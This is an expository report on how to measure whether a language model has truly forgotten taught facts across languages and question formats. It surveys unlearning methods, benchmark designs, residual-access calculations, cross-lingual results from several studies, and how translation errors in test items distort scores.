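# Measuring whether a language model has forgotten a fact across languages and question formats

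## What a test of forgetting has to establish

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. For large language models, the data are usually facts or passages of text that someone wants removed, such as a private person's address or a chapter of a novel. Developers alter the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), then usually check the result with a list of English questions. But a multilingual model can often state a fact in languages other than the one it learned the fact in, which Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call cross-linguistic spread in *μ²-Bench*. A model that has stopped answering in English may therefore still answer in German or Hindi, and tests in those languages can go wrong in ways that an English test does not.

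### Why developers remove facts

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Language models can memorize personal details from web pages and repeat them. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) cite the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the deletion rights in the California Consumer Privacy Act as motives for unlearning. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. They doubt that forgetting a former US president would mean much, since presidents appear throughout the training data.

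Copyright is another motive. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, note that models can reproduce protected works word for word, and that AI companies face numerous lawsuits over their training data. For safety, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks. They reason that a user who gets past a model's refusals still cannot extract knowledge the model no longer contains. Filtering a model's output takes fewer resources, but it gives limited protection once users have the model's parameters, as Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues note in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026).

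All of these motives apply to other languages as well as English. If a model gives out a Munich resident's home address in German, its failure to do so in English doesn't protect the resident. Someone looking for hazardous information can also ask in whichever language works.

### The model that never saw the data

An unlearning experiment divides the data into a forget set, which holds the facts to remove, and a retain set, which holds comparable facts that should stay. The aim is a model that behaves like one trained on all the original data except the forget set.

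The sure way to get such a model is to retrain from scratch without F. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this exact unlearning in *Simplicity Prevails* and treat it as the gold standard. Retraining removes the influence of the forget set by construction, but it requires the complete training data and paying for a full training run for every deletion request, so developers look for cheaper updates that come close.

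The comparison is practical in an experiment because the researchers teach the model the facts themselves. They train an existing model further on a few thousand new facts to produce the fine-tuned model. They then give a second copy of the original model the same training without the forget set to produce the reference model. Unlearning starts from the fine-tuned model and should end near the reference model. Residual access is the share of the gap between the two that remains after unlearning. Some papers call the reference model the "oracle", "retrain model" or "retain model", while others use "reference model" for the model before unlearning, which this report calls the fine-tuned model.

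A model that never saw the forget set still answers some questions about it correctly, by luck or by inference, so a test of forgetting should not require an unlearned model to get every question wrong. A model that misses them all has probably learned to avoid the answers, and that avoidance is itself a trace of the data. Maini and colleagues compare whole distributions of scores instead of matching the reference model's exact values, because two models trained without the forget set can assign different probabilities to the same answers if their random starting points differ.

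Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model which replies "I don't know" to everything has, in a certain sense, forgotten very well. Such a model is useless, and the retain set keeps a test from counting it as a success.

### How the main methods work

Most methods train the model further with a changed objective, which has one term for the forget set and usually another for the retain set. The simplest, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers it. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Gradient difference also includes the ordinary loss on the retain set, so training minimizes −L(forget) + L(retain).

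The loss in gradient ascent has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it until the model produces gibberish. Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, treats each forget-set answer as the rejected answer in a preference comparison. It multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2pᵝ/(pᵝ + p₀ᵝ), where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning and β is a setting. This weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the starting model and corrects for the length of the answer instead.

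Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers a model's internal representation of forget-set examples toward a fixed random vector at an intermediate layer, while keeping its representation of retain-set examples close to the original (Dang, Pham and colleagues, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, 2024).

A last approach trains the model to say "I don't know". Maini and colleagues train it directly on such replies. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, use direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another. The refusal is the favored answer and the truth is the rejected one. Bronec and Helcl object that a model must still hold knowledge of a person to refuse questions about that person. The objection matters for testing because these methods can fail differently.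 One model may produce nonsense where another declines to answer, and neither output proves that the fact is gone.

### TOFU and one invented birthplace

Most multilingual work on unlearning builds on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), the English benchmark by Maini and colleagues. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, 4,000 in all. They fixed many of the authors' attributes beforehand, including birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors are fictional, a model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning data. Researchers can't control a model's exposure to a real person in this way, because nobody can list every page that mentions that person.

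The model first learns about all 200 authors. Researchers then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 percent) and remember the rest. They use two more sets of questions, about real authors and general world knowledge, to detect damage to knowledge further from the target. TOFU removes whole authors, never single facts, so the model must forget an author's birthplace along with the other 19 answers about that person.

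Later researchers extended this design to other languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) uses machine translations of TOFU for tests in ten languages, and Xiang and colleagues add four languages to the English original. Skow and colleagues build a benchmark of 174 pairings of language and script partly from TOFU. Hwang and colleagues write 250 profiles of their own, also of invented people with 20 facts each.

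Consider an imaginary author in the style of TOFU, Helena Vasqueira, whose birthplace is Lisbon. A test in three languages might look like this:

| Language | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | In which city was Helena Vasqueira born? | Lisbon |
| German | In welcher Stadt wurde Helena Vasqueira geboren? | Lissabon |
| Hindi | हेलेना वास्केइरा का जन्म किस शहर में हुआ था? | लिस्बन |

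Suppose researchers teach a model this fact in English and later try to remove it with English examples. English is then a source language, meaning one used in the unlearning examples. German and Hindi, which appear only in the test, are held-out languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes designs with one source language and tests in all the others, and designs with several source languages and a test in one held-out language.

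A user can also ask a question in German and request the answer in English. Each pairing of a question language with an answer language is a route, which Skow and colleagues call native when the two languages are the same. Three languages make nine routes, three of them native. The English unlearning examples cover only the English-to-English route, so the model might still answer "Lisbon" on the other eight. Differences in script add more routes, since many people type Hindi in Latin letters.

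A language held out of unlearning may still be one in which the model learned the fact. In some experiments by Skow and colleagues, the model learns the facts in six languages and the unlearning uses between one and three of them. Hwang and colleagues keep their "hold-out" languages out of both the teaching and the unlearning. If the model still recalls a fact in a held-out language, it was trained on the fact in that language in the first design, while in the second the fact must have spread from the languages used for teaching.

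### When a wrong answer misleads

If the unlearned model fails the Hindi question about Vasqueira, the unlearning may have carried over from English to Hindi, but at least four other explanations would also account for the failure.

The translation may have changed the question. Shao and colleagues give the example of "which city" becoming a plain "where". In Hindi, किस शहर में ("in which city") becomes कहाँ ("where"), and the model can then truthfully answer पुर्तगाल ("Portugal"). A test that expects Lisbon counts this as wrong, and the score doesn't show that the question is at fault. A careful researcher would get a hint from the fine-tuned model, which has not yet forgotten anything but may get the same question wrong.

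Scoring can also miss a correct answer. The German reply might be "Lissabon" or "in der portugiesischen Hauptstadt" (in the Portuguese capital). The Hindi reply might be a Hindi sentence with "Lisbon" in Latin letters. A program that looks for the exact string लिस्बन rejects that sentence, even though a reader would learn from it where Vasqueira comes from. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues argue that an answer with the same meaning should count as a leak whatever its wording, and Hwang and colleagues point to mixed-language replies as a complication for evaluation.

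Looser scoring has the reverse problem. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) warn in *OpenUnlearning* that a measure of word overlap can reward the parts of an answer that have nothing to do with the fact. For example, "Helena Vasqueira was born in Porto" would score well even though the birthplace is wrong, because every other word matches the correct sentence.

The format of the question also matters. A model that replies "I don't know" to an open question might still pick Lisbon from a list of four cities, or give it when the question begins "Tell me the birthplace of". Maini and colleagues raise the possibility that unlearning changes a model's output only for a particular query and similar ones, and Shao and colleagues regard failure on one wording as weak evidence of forgetting. The reply itself can also be misleading. A model usually gives a highly probable answer, so if Porto becomes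 slightly more probable than Lisbon, the reply will be wrong even if the probability of Lisbon has hardly changed.

The remaining explanation is that the model could not answer the question in Hindi even before unlearning. It learned the birthplace from English text, and its Hindi may be too weak to connect हेलेना वास्केइरा with the Helena Vasqueira of its training data, or to produce the answer once it has made the connection. Counting this failure as forgetting makes the unlearning method look more effective than it is, especially in the languages the model handles worst, which are often those with the least training text. To avoid this error, the same Hindi question should be put to the fine-tuned model before unlearning. If that model cannot answer, the question cannot be used to measure forgetting.

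A correct answer also doesn't always show that the model has retained the fact. When Maini and colleagues generated their fictitious authors, they told GPT-4 to choose names that suited each author's place and year of birth, so the name often hints at the answer. Vasqueira sounds Portuguese, so a model with no training data about her could guess that she was born in Lisbon. On a question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. The reference model is again the natural check, since it must have guessed or inferred anything it gets right about Vasqueira. If it answers Lisbon as often as the unlearned model does, the unlearned model's correct answers are not evidence that it retained the fact.

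## Experiments that teach a fact and then remove it

Most of the evidence on whether forgetting carries over between languages comes from experiments in which researchers teach a model new facts and then try to remove them.

### From teaching to testing

TOFU uses invented people, but Shao and colleagues build their benchmark, CLLPU, from real topics that arose after July 23, 2024. Meta released the Llama 3.1 model they test on that date, so its original training data is unlikely to cover these topics.

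Suppose researchers teach a model facts about an invented author, Helena Vasqueira, in English, then try to remove them using only English examples. Afterwards, they ask the fine-tuned, reference and unlearned models in English, German and Hindi where she was born.

### Residual access

Skow and colleagues combine the three scores into one number for each route:

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_finetuned − p_reference)

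Here p is the answer likelihood, the probability the model gives to the written correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens and then over all questions on that route. R is the residual access, and 1 − R is the share removed.

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the German answer "Lissabon" a likelihood of 0.80, the reference model gives it 0.10, and the unlearned model gives it 0.45. The fine-tuned model is 0.70 above the reference model and the unlearned model is still 0.35 above it, so R is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5 and unlearning has removed 50 percent. If the unlearned model's likelihood were 0.10, R would be 0. If it were 0.03, R would be −0.1 and removal would be 110 percent, because the unlearned model would give the right answer less probability than the reference model, which was never trained on text about Vasqueira.

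A measure of forgetting is harder to interpret if it doesn't subtract the reference score. *Multilingual Amnesia* divides the unlearned model's probability by the fine-tuned model's and leaves out the reference model. In the German example that ratio is 0.56, and perfect unlearning would bring it to 0.125, not zero. A ratio of 0.2 could therefore mean that almost none of the fact remains or that a good deal of it does, depending on how well a model can guess the answer without being taught it.

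R is unstable in languages where fine-tuning barely taught the model the fact. If the fine-tuned model scores 0.12 in Hindi and the reference model scores 0.10, a change of only 0.01 in the unlearned model's score moves R by 0.5. Skow and colleagues therefore leave out languages in which the fine-tuned model had too little access to the fact.

### Stopping every method at the same point

The largest experiment of this type is the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, which Skow and colleagues released in September 2026. (A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions.) The experiment covers 174 pairings of language and script, 101 of them low-resource, meaning that little text exists to train on. It uses small models from three families, Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The Qwen and Llama models have three to four billion parameters.

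The team taught the facts to each model family in 27 languages, one language per model, for a total of 81 fine-tuned models. Another 22 models learned the facts in three, five or six languages. Every fine-tuned model has its own reference model, trained in the same languages. The team then applied SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately to each of the 81 single-language models, which produced 243 unlearned models. Another 44 came from Tiny Aya models that had learned the facts in three languages, bringing the total to 287. Scoring every question language against every answer language would take about 30,000 routes per model, so the team scored selected slices, such as all questions in a new language with answers in the language in which the model learned the facts.

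Comparing methods also requires deciding how long to run each one. With most methods, longer training makes the model forget more but also damages it more. Skow and colleagues point out that a method can look effective because the model has forgotten too much and now produces gibberish, or look gentle because the model has not yet forgotten anything. To prevent this, they save copies of the model at short intervals and measure progress in each source language as the fraction of the gap between the fine-tuned and reference models that has closed. They keep the first copy whose progress averages at least 0.95 across the source languages, with none below 0.90.

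With three source languages at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.91, for example, the average is just over 0.95 and training stops. At 1.00, 1.00 and 0.88 the average is higher, but training continues because one language is still too low. The held-out languages don't affect when training stops. Differences between methods in those languages can't come from one method having unlearned much more in the source languages than another.

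### What the other languages keep

Facts taught in one language transferred to others, but mostly when only the question was in another language. Compared with the model before teaching, the likelihood of the answer rose by an average of 0.82 in the teaching language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. Of the other languages, 53.5 percent met the minimum for inclusion when both were in that language.

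The table gives the results of unlearning in the language of teaching, as percentages of the gap to the reference model.

| Method | Removed in the source language | Removed, question in another language | Removed, question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
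| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

Testing only in the source language would not distinguish the three methods, because all of them appear to remove the fact there. But RMU reaches 90 percent removal in fewer than one in five of the other languages, and in its worst language the model keeps three quarters of its access to the fact. Testing with answers in the source language also misses most of this problem, because every method removes more than 90 percent of the access on those routes.

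The 110.5 percent for gradient difference means that the model's likelihoods for correct answers fell below the reference model's on average, which is more than forgetting requires. Some languages can still retain part of what was taught. For example, removal of 150, 105 and 75 percent in three languages averages 110 percent, but the third language retains a quarter of what the model gained from teaching. Gradient difference produces this kind of mixture, with almost 30 percent of the other languages falling short of 90 percent removal. An average of R over languages is therefore a poor guide to safety, and the result for the worst language and the share of languages above a threshold are more informative.

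The language that keeps the most access differs by method. Skow and colleagues identified this language in each of 70 models per method. Under RMU it was Russian for 27 models and English for 10. Under SimNPO the most frequent was Kannada, but no language came up more than five times. Under gradient difference, 12 of the 70 models had no language above the reference level. Most of the languages identified are low-resource, but Russian and Chinese also appear repeatedly, and neither is short of training text.

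Skow and colleagues also found that the languages whose scores rose most after teaching fell most after unlearning. When only the question was translated, the rankings of languages by gain and by loss had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 for SimNPO and gradient difference. This is partly because the fine-tuned model's score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. A language with a large loss can also still have a high score after unlearning.

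### When the model learned the fact in several languages

A fact about a real person is likely to appear in more than one language. Skow and colleagues approximated this with nine models, one for each combination of the three families and three sets of six languages. Each model learned the facts in all six languages of its set. The team then used SimNPO to make the model unlearn the facts in one, two or three of those languages, with the same stopping rule, and tested it in the others.

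With one source language, the average residual access in the other five was between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on the model, compared with about 0.18 for the same method in the single-language models. These figures come from different sets of test languages, so they are not exactly comparable. The likely reason for the difference is that a model that learned Vasqueira's birthplace only in English relies on that training to answer in German, while a model that also learned it in German does not. Removing the fact in English therefore leaves the second model's German training largely intact.

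Adding source languages lowered the average residual access, to between 0.40 and 0.73 with two and to between 0.17 and 0.52 with three. The choice of languages also matters, and the best combination is hard to predict. English was the best single source for eight of the nine models. But for Tiny Aya and Qwen, on the set of English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, the best trio was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, which leaves out English and includes Japanese, the worst single source. When the team resampled the authors, this trio stayed first in only 24 percent of draws for Tiny Aya and 31 percent for Qwen, so its rank is uncertain. Still, the same combinations tended to do well or badly when the team changed the order of the training data or the facts to forget.

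Skow and colleagues use this regularity in a selection method called COVER. It measures how similarly the model represents harmless sentences in different languages to predict which source languages will cover the others best. On facts not used to develop it, COVER left 7.8 to 27.3 percent less residual access in the held-out languages than an average trio of source languages did.

Unlearning in all six languages stops most of the leaks. The team had the nine models write out answers and used a second language model to judge which answers stated the fact in full and which were gibberish.

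| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that give the fact in full | Gibberish | Fall in likelihood on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

After English-only unlearning, more than half of the answers still revealed the fact. Unlearning in six languages reduced this to about one in seven but produced more than five times as much gibberish. Skow and colleagues also describe all-language unlearning as more damaging to retained facts. This is true compared with the best trio of languages, but the difference from English alone is only 0.001. The comparison favors the trio because the team picked it after seeing the results for all the trios, whereas a developer with a new unlearning request would have to choose the languages in advance.

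### Every source language against every test language

CLLPU pairs each fact to forget with a similar fact to keep. For example, it matches a fact about Hurricane Helene with the same kind of fact about Hurricane Milton, another major Atlantic storm of 2024. It has 800 such pairs, in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. If a model loses the Milton fact along with the Helene fact, the unlearning method has damaged related knowledge too, which a general test of reading or reasoning might not detect.

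Shao and colleagues taught the facts to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) in all ten languages. They then applied each unlearning method in one language at a time, called the source language, and tested each resulting model in all ten. The results for each method form a ten-by-ten matrix, with source languages in the rows and test languages in the columns. The ten diagonal cells show results in the source language, and the other ninety show transfer to other languages. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

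For the 500 pairs where the aim was to forget in every language, the fine-tuned model scored 0.766 on the facts to forget and the reference model scored 0.208. After SimNPO, the average was 0.147 in the source language and 0.164 in the others. After gradient ascent, the averages were 0.019 and 0.044. All of these averages are below the reference model's score, so on average the methods caused too much forgetting. Using word overlap in the formula for R, SimNPO's residual access in the other languages is (0.164 − 0.208) / (0.766 − 0.208), or about −0.08. Shao and colleagues nevertheless call the forgetting incomplete, because all six of their methods score higher outside the source language than in it.

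Results on the matched facts, which the model should have kept, support the same conclusion. In languages other than the source, SimNPO lowered the score on these facts from 0.763 to 0.433, and gradient ascent lowered it to 0.047. In the source language, SimNPO left them intact, at 0.779. The retain examples seem to protect knowledge only in their own language, so part of what looks like successful transfer is unintended damage.

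Scores for individual language pairs vary far more than the averages. When Shao and colleagues applied gradient difference in Bengali and tested in English, the score on the facts to forget was 0.519, which means that much of the knowledge remained. When they applied it in English and tested in Bengali, the score was 0.009. Gradient ascent was less effective when applied in Arabic, leaving an average score of 0.221 in the other languages, whereas applying it in English or Japanese brought scores close to zero in every language.

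Some of this asymmetry may come from how long each run lasted. Shao and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its scores in the source language, favoring low scores on the facts to forget and high scores on neighboring facts. They did not require equal forgetting across runs. If the English run was harsher than the Bengali run, it would have done more damage in every language. The gap between 0.519 and 0.009 is too wide to dismiss, but repeating the runs and stopping each at the same level of forgetting would show how much of the gap is due to the languages.

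The other 300 pairs test the opposite aim of removing a fact in one language while leaving it available in the rest. None of the six methods managed this. Gradient difference had the best average in the other languages, at 0.179, compared with 0.807 before unlearning. Shao and colleagues regard this setting as a stress test of control because no retrained model could serve as a reference. Training a model on the fact in nine languages would let the fact spread to the tenth.

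### Languages that never carried the fact

The six-language models of the Tensor and CLLPU have seen the fact in every test language. Hwang and colleagues designed μ²-Bench to separate the languages in which the model was taught the fact from those the fact only spread to. One version teaches and unlearns the fact in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and holds out Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. The other teaches and unlearns it in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and holds out English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu. Each group of four has two high-resource and two low-resource languages, and each held-out group has two languages in Latin script and two in other scripts.

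Facts taught in four languages spread substantially to the held-out ones. After the first version's teaching, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) gave the correct answers an average probability of almost 100 percent in the teaching languages and about 56 percent in the held-out languages. A judge model accepted 77 percent of its written answers in the held-out languages.

Hwang and colleagues then used four methods to remove 2 of the 200 people. Choi, Min and Choo designed one of these methods, LingTea, for multilingual models in 2024. In the held-out languages, which the unlearning examples leave out, LingTea cut the average probability from 56 to 26 percent, but the share of accepted answers only from 77 to 73 percent. Across all models, settings and measures, LingTea came first more often in the held-out languages (72 of 84 comparisons) than in the teaching languages (58 of 84).

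These results measure something different from the Tensor's, because Hwang and colleagues tune every method so that the probability of the retained answers stays at 90 percent of its earlier level. Under that limit, some methods forget very little anywhere. With ten people to remove, gradient ascent on Gemma lowered the probability of the answers to be forgotten from 100 to 87 percent in the teaching languages of the first version, and from 51 to 50 percent in the held-out ones. The small drop in the held-out languages doesn't show a failure of transfer, since there was little forgetting to transfer. The reference model also differs from the model under test by more than the forget set, because it learns the retained facts in all eight languages of its version, while the model under test learns them in four.

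Hwang and colleagues found no general pattern in how forgetting varied across the held-out languages. In the second version, where the facts to remove concerned two people, LingTea lowered Gemma's answer probability by 84 percent in held-out languages with non-Latin scripts and by 40 percent in those with Latin scripts. For Qwen2.5 the order was reversed, with drops of 27 percent in the non-Latin group and 40 percent in the Latin group.

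### Earlier studies and the dispute over which languages keep the fact

Research on the question began in 2024. According to the summary in *Multilingual Amnesia*, Choi, Min and Choo found that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others and can leave sensitive information exposed in low-resource languages.

In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) wrote false claims into 100 news stories and trained Llama 3 on the stories in one of nine languages, alongside real news in English. They asked the model 100 questions in each language and counted the answers that repeated a false claim. After training on the Hausa stories, the model repeated false claims 82 times when asked in Hausa and at most 11 times in any other language. False claims taught in English carried over more to other languages.

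When the false news had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94 percent of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the news had been in another language, it removed 90 percent for English questions and 63 percent for questions in high-resource languages. It removed fewer in low-resource languages, and in some cases, especially Armenian, false answers became more frequent. Unlearning in the language of the news instead removed 97 percent in that language and 84 percent in low-resource languages, but it had little effect in high-resource languages and increased false answers to English questions by 11 percent. Only unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language removed nearly all false answers in every language.

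Two studies from January 2026 used translated versions of TOFU. *Multilingual Amnesia* taught Aya Expanse (8 billion parameters) the facts in ten languages and unlearned them in one. It reports that forgetting stays mostly in the source language and disputes the importance that Lu and Koehn give to resource level. Of the types of linguistic distance it compared, grammatical similarity best predicted transfer, but only weakly (correlations of 0.35 to 0.40). *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* also found that most methods fail outside the source language. Its own method, UNLEARN, finds and removes the directions in the model's parameters tied to the facts. Forgetting with UNLEARN carried over between English, Spanish and Italian, and less well to Hindi and Chinese in their own scripts.

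The studies differ on whether a fact survives in low-resource languages, languages with a different grammar, languages with a different script, or no consistent group. They also differ on which language unlearning transfers from most strongly. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, unlearning in Russian left the probability in English at 0.20 of its earlier value, while unlearning in English left the probability in Russian at 0.38, so Russian was the stronger source. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning* found that unlearning transfers better from English to other languages than from those languages to English. English was also the stronger source in the Bengali result in CLLPU and the single-source results in the Tensor.

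Several differences of design could account for this.

| Study | Languages that teach the fact | Languages used to unlearn it | When unlearning stops | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Koehn | One of nine | English, the teaching language, both, or 20 others | When quality on real news has dropped by more than 20% | Number of answers with a false claim |
| *Multilingual Amnesia* | All ten | One | After five passes through the data | Probability relative to the fine-tuned model |
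| Shao and colleagues | All ten | One | At the best balance of scores in the source language | Word overlap |
| Hwang and colleagues | Four of eight | The same four | At settings that keep 90% of retained probability | Probability and judged answers |
| Skow and colleagues | One to six | One to six | When 95% of the source-language gap has closed | Residual access |

The language in which the model learns a fact probably matters most. In Lu and Koehn's experiments, unlearning in English worked well in all languages when the model had learned the claims from English, but poorly in low-resource languages when it had learned them from another language. The difference seems to come more from where the model learned the claim than from a property of low-resource languages. Lu and Koehn also found that the model often answered questions in low-resource languages partly in the language of the false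 news, which fits this explanation. When an experiment teaches the fact in all ten languages, no single language is its source, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern.

The same difference may explain why results conflict on unlearning in many languages at once. When Lu and Koehn used 20 languages, false answers rose by 30 percent for English questions and by 117 percent for low-resource languages outside the 20. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning*, unlearning in all languages but one improved the result for every held-out language, and in the Tensor experiment, unlearning in more source languages left less access to the facts. The Tensor sources were all languages in which the model had learned the facts, while Lu and Koehn's 20 languages included neither English nor the language of the false news. Lu and Koehn also spread twice the data over 20 languages, so each language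 had about a tenth of the usual number of examples.

The stopping point can reverse a result on its own. The Tensor's six-language experiments and CLLPU both teach facts in every test language and then unlearn them in one, the source language. After unlearning with SimNPO, most of the access in the other languages remains in the Tensor, but in CLLPU it falls, on average, below the reference level. The Tensor stops training once 95 percent of the source-language gap has closed. CLLPU's SimNPO runs went to about 111 percent of that gap, measured by word overlap, and also removed many facts the models were meant to keep. The two papers also use different scores, which matters because a modest fall in the probability of the right answer can be enough to make the written answer wrong.

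The scores also make the dispute over direction hard to settle. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning* rates forgetting with a statistical test and counts a p-value above 0.1 as success. For Llama 3, UNLEARN had a p-value of 0.197 from English to Spanish and 0.182 from Spanish to English. Both pass, but the difference between them doesn't measure how much more of the fact is left in one language than in the other. The Russian and English ratios in *Multilingual Amnesia* do measure the size of the effect, but without the reference model's score in each language, part of the difference between 0.20 and 0.38 could be because the answers are easier for a model to guess in one language than in the other.

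## Checking the translated questions

Comparing what a model still knows in Hindi and in German only makes sense if the questions in both languages ask for the same fact. Nearly all the non-English questions in these experiments are machine translations. A faulty translation can make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has, or less.

### How a bad translation changes the score

If the Hindi translation of a question about Helena Vasqueira changes "in which city" to "where", the model may answer "Portugal", which is true but is scored as forgetting. A mistranslated name has the same effect. Suppose a translator changes the name of another invented author, Grace Field, to "Grace Feld" because *Feld* is German for "field". The German question is then about someone the model was never trained on.

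Other errors make a model seem to remember. Hwang and colleagues found that a Chinese translation had changed a question about Christopher Davis's biggest fear into one about his "biggest fear of death". The expected answer was the fear of death, so a model that knows nothing about Davis could answer correctly. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that translating a question separately from its answer options can also reveal the right option through grammatical gender. In German, for example, "Ihr Lieblingsinstrument ist die …" ("Her favorite instrument is the …") can end in *Geige* (violin) but not in *Klavier*, *Cello* or *Schlagzeug*, because those three nouns take *das*.

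Suppose 100 Hindi questions are all translated accurately, and the fine-tuned model answers 80 correctly, the reference model 10 and the unlearned model 40. The table shows what happens if ten otherwise typical questions are mistranslated.

| The 100 Hindi questions | Fine-tuned | Reference | Unlearned | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 80 | 10 | 40 | 0.43 |
| Ten that no model answers as expected | 72 | 9 | 36 | 0.43 |
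| Ten that give away the answer | 82 | 19 | 46 | 0.43 |
| Ten that only the fine-tuned model can answer as expected | 80 | 9 | 36 | 0.38 |

The unlearned model's raw score falls to 36 or rises to 46, depending on the error. Residual access stays at 0.43 in the second and third rows because the errors affect all three models alike. This stability is a good reason to prefer residual access to raw scores when comparing languages.

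The last row shows how this protection can fail. If researchers also teach the facts with the faulty translations, the fine-tuned model learns to answer "Lisbon" to a "where" question. After unlearning, the model may answer "Portugal" instead, and the test then overstates how much it has forgotten. This could happen in CLLPU, where Shao and colleagues use the same translated questions for teaching and testing.

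### Measured effects on other benchmarks

Most measurements of how translation errors affect scores come from translated tests of general ability. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, find that translation errors are associated with drops in accuracy large enough to measure in percentage points. The drops remain after they control for faults in the English original and for whether the model answers the English question correctly. The errors may not cause the drops, though, because some questions may be hard both to translate and to answer in the other language.

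*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages. Models did worse in some languages than in others, but most of the gap disappeared once the team corrected translation errors and inconsistent ways of extracting the answer from the model's output. The result combines both corrections, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from translation. Math problems may also be more sensitive to translation errors than questions about a birthplace, since one wrong number changes the solution.

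It is hard to say whether the problem is worse in languages with little training text. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that translation errors shifted results even in Spanish, one of the best-supported languages. According to the paper, less well-supported languages will probably have more translation errors but also more genuine mistakes by the model, so the share of wrong answers due to translation could be larger or smaller than in Spanish.

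Human review helps but is difficult to extend to every question. *Global MMLU* (2024) is a multilingual version of MMLU, an English exam with thousands of multiple-choice questions. Its makers used Google Translate for every language, then professional and volunteer native speakers edited the results. Each language needed at least 50 human-translated questions to be included, so most of the exam in some languages may be unedited machine translation. *Recovered in Translation* documents four types of error in the MMLU translations from this project and an earlier one, Okapi.

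### Translating the fact along with the question

A translator who sees only a question may lack the information to translate it correctly. Xiang and colleagues quote a TOFU question that asks for the author born in Kuwait City on "08/09/1956". The fine-tuned model's answer gives the date as September 8, but a translator who assumes the American order would write "9. August 1956" in German.

For CLLPU, Shao and colleagues therefore gave their translator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both the English question and a structured record of the fact. The record includes the type of relation, the expected answer, the kind of answer and the supporting passage. If the kind of answer is a city, for example, a translation that asks "where" would not fit the record. The English question shows which wording to follow, because each fact has one main question and three rewordings.

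The team then checked the translations in three stages. First, Gemini translated each item back into English without seeing the original. It then compared the two English versions in a separate step, and any item that failed went back for retranslation. Because Gemini might make the same mistakes in both directions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 next reviewed every translation against the record and the English question, without seeing Gemini's verdict. Finally, people who knew both English and the language in question audited 2,000 translations drawn at random from those GPT-5.5 had accepted, and all 2,000 passed.

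Even if all the translations in a sample of 2,000 are correct, some of the others may be faulty. If a share *e* of all translations is faulty, the chance of drawing 2,000 correct ones in a row is (1 − *e*)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *e* is 0.15 percent, so the true error rate is probably no higher than that. CLLPU has 64,800 translated items (7,200 in each of nine languages), so an error rate of 0.15 percent would mean about 97 faulty items.

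The limit for a single language is much looser. Shao and colleagues don't say how many of the 2,000 items came from each language, but an even split would give about 222. The same calculation then allows an error rate of up to 1.3 percent, or again about 97 items, so the audit can't rule out that nearly all the remaining errors are in one language, such as Swahili. A limit that holds for all nine languages at once, with the same confidence, would be 2.3 percent per language.

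These limits assume that the auditors notice every error. If they miss half, the limits double. The auditors also judged whether each translation was fluent and natural, so 2,000 passes without one objection is surprising. Adding deliberately faulty translations to the sample would have shown how many the auditors catch.

Still, the translation errors consistent with the audit are too few to explain CLLPU's main findings. Even if all 97 possible errors affected the 500 facts that the model should forget in every language, they would change an average score by at most about 0.005. SimNPO's average scores for the source language and the other languages differed by 0.017, and the scores for the two directions between Bengali and English differed by 0.51 under gradient difference.

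### What back-translation can miss

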